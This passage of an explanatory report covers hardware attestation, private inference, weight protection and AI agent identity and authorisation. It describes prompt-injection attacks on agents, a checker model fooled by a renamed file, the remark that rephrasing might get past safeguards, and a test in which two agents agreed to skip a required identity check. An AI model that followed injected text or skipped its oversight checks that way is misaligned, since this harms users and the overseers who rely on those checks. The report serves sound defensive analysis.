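In outline, a program asks OpenAI's interface for relaxed safeguards by including a setting such as "daybreak_red" in its request. Anyone can include the setting, but it works only if OpenAI has approved the organisation and an owner has turned on access for the project. OpenAI gave the example of a request to write and document an exploit for a published vulnerability. On a default account, GPT-5.5's safeguards flagged the chat, and the user saw an invitation to apply to the programme. Rephrasing the request might get past the safeguards, but it couldn't raise the account's access level.

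Approving a user doesn't settle whether a particular task is legitimate. A tester may have a contract to attack one company's servers but no right to attack another's. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and it may still block an approved user whose request is ambiguous. The security key doesn't help the service make this decision. A client could sign an order naming the systems and dates, much as the manager in the earlier example signed a purchase, and the service could check each task against it.

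### A rule about nationality

In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. A device key can't establish a user's nationality, since an American could lend the device to a French colleague. The device's location can't establish it either, since foreign nationals may live in the US and Americans abroad.

To apply such a rule, a company has to examine documents, and many common ones aren't enough because, like most US driving licences, they don't show citizenship. Once the company has checked a user's passport, it can record the result next to the user's public key and rely on the key at later sign-ins, as long as the user doesn't let anyone else use it. Business customers are harder to check. If 200 employees use a tool that reaches the model through one API key, the AI company sees one customer, and only the employer can find out who sent each request.

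### Servers that prove themselves to users

When someone sends a question to an AI service, encryption normally protects it only as far as the provider's server. Schneier on Security explains that servers need the unencrypted data to do useful work with it, unless they use computationally demanding techniques that calculate on encrypted data. Private inference services instead run the model inside protected hardware, and the user's device sends a question only after the server has passed attestation.

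Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing all follow this plan. They also send requests through relays that hide the user's internet address, which makes it harder for an operator to route a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. The services differ in who makes the hardware and what outsiders can inspect.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
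| Announced | June 2024 | November 2025 | April 2025 |
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | Google's own AI chips, with AMD processors | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| What the company opened to outsiders | Software images for its servers, source code for some parts, and a version that researchers can run on a Mac | A technical summary and an outside audit | Program hashes in a log held by another company, a white paper and an outside audit |

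Apple lets researchers examine the software most closely. An iPhone sends data to a server only if the server's software appears in a public log, and researchers can download and test that software. But Apple also designs the chips and runs the servers, so users have to trust one company for the hardware, the attestation and the data center.

Meta's design separates these roles to some extent. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains that AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware is meant to shut out even Meta's own administrators. The first services handled text in WhatsApp, and Meta has since announced an extension to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). Because AMD and NVIDIA make the chips, Meta can't forge their attestation unless the hardware or its firmware is compromised. However, Meta physically possesses the servers,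 a situation AMD excludes from its promises.

Google made less of its service open to inspection at launch. The security company NCC Group audited the service in 2025 and concluded that Google had limited the risk to users' data well, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose that data. This exception matters more to people who want protection from Google itself than to those who mainly fear hackers or a single dishonest employee.

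Audits can find serious faults even when the hardware works. Before Meta launched its WhatsApp service, Trail of Bits found several flaws that defeated the service's privacy protections, all of which Meta patched. The auditors warned that any unmeasured input can become a weakness. For example, if a program reads a settings file after the enclave has recorded the program's hash, an operator could change the file to make the program send out private data without changing the attestation report. The auditors missed the relay attack described earlier.

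### Encrypted chats and the EFF's objections

In September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, questioned whether server enclaves belong in private messaging at all in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation hold the keys, so mathematics prevents the messaging company from reading it. The EFF is less worried about AI features that run entirely on a phone, but when a feature needs a larger model, the messages go to a company's server and the user has to trust hardware in that company's possession.

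In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces a similar article for the American Civil Liberties Union, the technologist dkg argues that confidential computing rests on shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. He says people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices. The attacks described earlier support his argument. Meta owns the servers, employs the technicians and writes the program inside the enclave. It also writes the WhatsApp app that checks the attestation, so a malicious update could skip the check. But that risk exists without AI, because a malicious update could also copy messages straight from the phone.

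The companies argue that many people want help from models too large to run on a phone, and that most AI services process users' questions on ordinary servers, where only company rules and access controls stop staff from reading them. An enclave makes it much harder to read the questions secretly, because an insider has to open a machine or find a flaw, and researchers can check at least some of the software.

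Both arguments can be right because they start from different situations. Private inference is safer for someone who would otherwise paste a conversation into an ordinary chatbot. But if the conversation would otherwise have stayed on the participants' phones, private inference makes it less safe, because it now exists unencrypted in one more place, and the other participants may not know. The EFF therefore wants AI features kept out of encrypted conversations unless users opt in, and an easy way to turn them off.

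### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

Privacy also conflicts with the monitoring that AI companies use to catch misuse. For some business customers, OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, an arrangement called zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains that a safety system can examine each request as it arrives, but requests that individually look like ordinary research can together amount to preparation for a cyberattack.

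In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to close this gap. It looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal, so that staff don't have to read the conversation (Axios). OpenAI announced the system before publishing the technical details, so outsiders couldn't yet judge how it kept staff away from the data. By November, customers with zero data retention had to set up Private Safety Processing before they could use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, and US law requires it to report such material.

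In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes remote attestation and confidential computing as a basis for such systems. Customers could then verify which safety program examines their data and what it can send out. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Appeals are difficult because a customer who believes a signal was wrong may have to reveal the conversation to prove it. Updates are difficult because a company needs to respond to new attacks within hours, but each new version of the safety program has a new hash, and customers must decide whether to accept it.

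### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without an account, a security key or the developer's safeguards. To prevent this, a developer can keep the weights encrypted and use attested key release, as described earlier, to control which servers can decrypt them.

In 2024, OpenAI called for extending this protection to AI chips, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU whose identity and software had been verified. It listed this first among six security measures for advanced AI, which also included better physical security in data centres, and said the measures would need further research and investment. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in which only a small trusted program could decrypt the data. Neither publication shows how much of the company's computing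 now works this way.

RAND's influential 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. It recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. According to the report, no developer could yet reach the highest level.

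Attestation helps most against an attacker who copies an encrypted file or connects an unapproved server, but it does little against someone who can approve new software. An engineer could add the hash of a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk to the approved list, and the key broker, following its rules, would release the key. Changes to the list therefore need a second person's approval, as with an HSM quorum. Anthropic says it requires two people to authorise access to the weights of its more capable models.

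Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, which helps even if an attacker controls an approved server. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the attacker can send out 10 million bits per second without setting off an alarm. The theft would take a little over nine days. At a thousand times that speed, it would take about 13 minutes, too little time for most security teams to notice and respond.

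## Can an AI agent have a hardware-rooted identity?

An AI agent can use a key in secure hardware, but the key identifies the machine that holds it, not the agent. The agent is software, so its owner can copy it, move it to another machine or change its behaviour by editing its instructions.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that if someone copies an agent's folder to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. Similarly, a hash stays the same if someone installs the same files twice or restores them after their permission has ended (*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, 2026). Lawyers also face the question of how to count copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to work on a network, and asks whether it is now one agent or seventeen.

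Hardware can distinguish some of these copies, because a key that can't leave its chip isn't copied along with the folder. But the key identifies the machine rather than the agent, so two copies on one server may share a key, and an agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud needs a new one.

### Four things an identity can name

People use "agent identity" for at least four things, and hardware gives different evidence about each.

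| What the identity names | Usual evidence | What hardware can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A signature from a TPM or enclave key | This chip signed, unless someone has extracted the key |
| The program, including its instructions and tools | A measurement in an attestation report | The machine loaded these files, if the measurement covers them |
| The model | A hash of the weights | The machine loaded these weights, if it measured them |
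| The person or firm the agent acts for | A signed delegation | A key registered to that person or firm signed it |

If an agent calls a model on another company's servers, attestation of its own machine can't verify the model. Even a correct hash of the weights reveals little about the agent, because two firms can give the same model different instructions and tools. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

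Tools are easier to specify. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) suggests, as a research idea, fixing an agent's tools when it starts and including them in the measurement, so that a service knows what the agent can use. The paper acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email could leak a customer list.

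Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues.

### Following one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent running on her company's server to fix a bug in a software package called "parser" and publish the new version. The package registry, the site that distributes the package, must decide whether to accept the upload. The steps below combine ordinary server certificates with a design from *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026). Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

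A small program called the authenticator runs separately from the agent and creates a key in the server's TPM. The agent can request signatures but never holds the key. The attestation shows the registry that the key is in a genuine TPM, but not which program is requesting signatures. Ganesan grades this evidence from level 0, for a key in ordinary software, to level 3, for a key in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. A TPM reaches only level 2 because it protects the key but not the agent.

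**A short-lived certificate.** Many data centres use SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. An issuing service checks which process is requesting a certificate and where it runs, then issues one that soon expires. The certificate shows the registry that the request comes from the company's coding service, and a thief who copies the certificate and its key has little time to use them. But the certificate covers "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so it would be the same if the agent had just read something malicious.

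**The developer's delegation.** The developer uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate, a list of limits on what the agent may do. The mandate names the agent's key and allows the agent to publish the package "parser" until 18:00. Its hash is the challenge that the passkey signs, much as when the manager approved a purchase in the earlier example. The registry can then verify that someone with her passkey accepted these limits. If the agent hands part of the job to a helper, the helper's mandate can only be narrower. It could allow the helper to publish "parser" until 17:00, but not until 19:00, and not a different package.

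When the agent asks to publish version 2.1, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the action together with the registry's challenge, an increasing counter and the registry's web address. The address comes from the live connection, so a misled model can't obtain a signature for one site and use it at another. The registry can then verify that this key authorised this upload within the developer's limits.

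The registry's checks still don't show why the agent made the request. Suppose the bug report contained hidden instructions to add code that steals passwords, and the agent followed them, an attack called prompt injection. The registry would accept the harmful version because the machine is genuine, the certificate is current, the mandate allows the agent to publish "parser", and the signature is valid.

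We can learn a lot from attestation about how a program behaves if it follows fixed steps. An agent chooses its steps based partly on the text it reads, so Kurtz and Krawiecka regard its behaviour as an open problem that attesting the machine can't solve. They also describe a test in which two agents treated their own policy as negotiable and agreed to skip one of the identity checks it required. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to enforce such checks.

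### Can a system tell a misled agent from an obedient one?

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested hardware keystores for agents that sign documents and code. Moving the key into hardware stops attackers from stealing it through injected instructions, but anyone who can mislead the agent can still get the hardware to sign what they choose.

Their main defence requires the person to commit to the document before the agent reads anything from outside. The person's software records the approved document's hash where the agent can't change it. If the agent later requests a signature on anything else, the hashes differ and the system refuses, without using a model to judge the request.

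This works when a developer has already reviewed a patch and only wants the agent to apply it. If she asks the agent to find the fix itself, this can't work because there is no patch to hash yet. In that case, the system uses a second model to check whether the request fits her original instruction, and sends the request to a person for approval.

Without the defences, injected instructions succeeded in 26 of 144 attempts (18.1%). With them, none succeeded. That is good evidence but not proof, because an attack that works 2% of the time would still fail 144 times in a row in about one test in 18 (0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.055).

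The second model was easy to fool. When the researchers replaced "contract.txt" with a document called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the model approved it in all 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio accept this, and say their guarantee depends on asking a person whenever nobody has committed to a document in advance. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the person decides well. The researchers ran most of the work on software that imitates a hardware keystore and confirmed that the key-handling part also works with a real TPM.

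### Binding an agent's records to its machine

After something goes wrong, an investigator may want to know what the agent did and which model it was running. The agent's software can keep a signed log, but if an attacker has altered that software, the log may be false. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to one kept by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding something closer to a sealed flight recorder.

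The method uses the quotes described earlier. The agent's software hashes the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce, and the TPM signs the result along with its start-up registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model. Sokolov tested four cases. A normal record passed, a changed model measurement and a replayed quote each produced a warning, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote failed.

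These results show that the components work together, but Sokolov acknowledges that they don't show the method works on a real AI server, because the TPM was a software emulator and the model measurement was a made-up value, not a hash of real weights. A TPM also signs whatever outcome the software sends it, so hijacked software could submit a false one without changing the start-up registers. Proof-of-Guardrail ties the response more strongly to the measured program, because that program itself receives the response and computes its hash. An auditor can't easily check a reported outcome by running the model again, since the same input may produce a different output.

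### A register of agents

Christopher Drake, who runs the identity company 1id.com, wants hardware to limit how many identities one operator can create. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) applies this idea to spam. An AI agent can write endless unique messages and send them from endless new accounts, so Drake proposes that automated senders sign each email with a hardware key. Mail servers could then build a reputation for each sender.

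An issuer may link several devices to one agent, but may link each device to only one agent. Creating 10,000 identities with that issuer would take 10,000 devices, which Drake estimates at $20 to $2,000 each. The top tiers include TPMs and security keys. Apple's Secure Enclave protects keys well but ranks lower because its owner can erase its key and create a new one as often as they like.

The link between a device and an agent is permanent, so that a spammer can't start again with the same hardware. This permanence would also seem to affect an honest person who buys the spammer's old laptop.

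Drake accepts that malware on a device can send attested email, but argues that a botnet of 10,000 computers would then have only 10,000 identities, not millions. That limit is real, though the botnet's operator would pay nothing for those identities. His estimate that extracting a key costs $50,000 to $200,000 per chip is too high for some of the hardware in his top tier, since the equipment for the faulTPM attack on AMD's built-in TPMs cost far less. Each extraction still yields only one identity, so the lower cost weakens his argument less than it weakens his estimate.

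The signature identifies the agent's hardware, but Drake says it doesn't identify the person the agent writes for. The signature also lets anyone who receives several messages link them to one machine. He therefore advises against the direct form for people's own email and offers a version that reveals less.

His companion draft, *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), extends the idea to other services. It copies the structure of internet domain names, with one authority that sets the rules, operators that keep the databases and competing registrars that enrol agents. He calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department", because other organisations would have to judge how agents behave.

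Both drafts are individual submissions to the IETF, which anyone may make. They date from April 2026 and expire in October. Drake's company runs a beta version of the email scheme, which shows that it can run, but the proposal depends on many independent mail services and registrars joining.

### Delegated payments and the FIDO Alliance

Larger companies have focused on proving what the user allowed. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on agent authentication, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. It wants agents to sign in for users without holding their passwords or passkeys, and wants services to be able to tell the user's actions from the agent's. A second group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is working on payments. It started from two existing designs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

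Kaushik explains that a mandate in Google's protocol starts "open" and is later "closed". A user who wants running shoes for at most €100 can approve the final basket herself if she is present. If she plans to be away, she signs an open mandate with her limits, and the agent later closes it for a specific basket, such as a €95 pair. Verifiable Intent turns her authorisation into evidence that the shop and the bank can each check, and it can show each of them only the parts that party needs.

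This would help in a dispute over whether she agreed to spend €95. It would help less if hidden text on a shop's web page led the agent to choose a bad pair, because the purchase would still be within her limits.

In a September article for the World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still listed phishing-resistant ways for users to authorise agents among the tasks ahead. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has published a separate draft for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the draft would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised.

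None of this necessarily gives the agent a hardware key. Kaushik says the user's key often depends on device-based authentication, but the agent's own key could be stored in an ordinary file. In *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), slides for the Confidential Computing Summit, the speaker complains that no payment protocol requires a hardware root of trust for agents.

There is also no agreed way for agents to request access. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated proposals called AAuth, an IETF working group's draft, and many others. Companies are already trying proposals without waiting for a standard. In December, Anthropic began beta support for another one, the Workload Authorization Grant (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials*).

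### What does a person's approval add?

Most of these designs rely on a person to authorize risky actions, and companies have begun to sell products for this. For example, Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that Token introduced fingerprint authentication for agents in October.

A touch on a security key doesn't show who prepared the request. If an agent runs on the same computer, it may have opened the page, filled in the order and triggered the prompt. The owner may touch the key thinking the prompt belongs to their own sign-in, and the service can't distinguish the two cases. The agent may also have written the explanation on the screen, and if the agent has been misled, that explanation will probably be misleading too.

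Ganesan's design replaces the usual flags with one for an agent acting within its mandate and another for a person's approval of the particular action, so the service can at least distinguish the two cases.

An agent that controls only the computer cannot control a separate display, such as the owner's phone. In Ganesan's design, however, the authenticator on the agent's machine prepares the summary that the phone shows, so an attacker who took over the authenticator might be able to send the phone a false summary. Ganesan does not analyze attackers with administrator rights.

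Even a truthful display may not show the owner enough. "Publish parser 2.1" fits on a phone screen, but the owner can't tell from it whether one of the 400 changed lines steals passwords.

People can also run out of time to review requests. If an agent makes 200 requests an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check, the owner needs 67 minutes to review an hour's work. For this reason, Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people can approve requests fast enough to keep up with autonomous agents. Mandates reduce the number of requests, but nobody reviews the individual actions they cover in advance.

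### Loose permissions and stolen credentials

Many engineers think hardware identity addresses the wrong problem. They argue that agents mostly cause harm because they have too much access or because nothing checks their actions before they act. A hardware key would protect such an agent's identity, but the agent could still do the same damage. These engineers would rather focus on narrow permissions and software that checks each action, an approach that also works on machines without suitable hardware.

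The five incidents that Ganesan collected give this view some support.

| Incident | What happened | Would a hardware key have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub agent (2025) | Text in a public bug report led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories | No, because the agent used its own valid access |
| Comment and Control (2026) | The title of a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which leaked secrets | Partly: it couldn't leak, but the agents could still misuse it |
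| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Crafted files and names leaked tokens and got around safeguards | Partly: against the leaks only |
| Nx (2025) | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Yes, against copying |
| Shai-Hulud (2025–2026) | A worm stole publishing tokens and used them to spread | Yes, against use from other machines |

Narrower permissions would have limited the GitHub leak, while a hardware key would have made no difference. Ganesan chose these cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they can't show which kind is most common.

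Attestation doesn't make the text an AI agent reads harmless. In June, researchers showed that a one-cent transfer with instructions in its memo field could hijack an agent at the bank Bunq. The agent is supposed to read memos, so attesting it wouldn't remove the danger. The speaker at the Confidential Computing Summit calls this attack "impossible" for an attested agent on one slide, but concedes in the appendix that someone can still trick an attested agent this way, and recommends fixed limits on what the agent may do.

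The better reply is that theft is a separate risk, which narrow permissions don't prevent. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or access tokens. Another survey found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for such connections, of which 2,117 were valid. A thief who found a valid secret wouldn't need to mislead an agent. Narrow permissions limit what the thief can do, but the thief can keep doing it until someone notices.

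Shai-Hulud shows why a developer might want both. If the publishing key had been in hardware, the worm couldn't have stolen it, but it could still have tried to publish from the victim's computer. Ganesan's authenticator would refuse requests from programs it hadn't started, although it can't reliably identify those programs on some operating systems. For that case, the design also requires a person to approve each new release.
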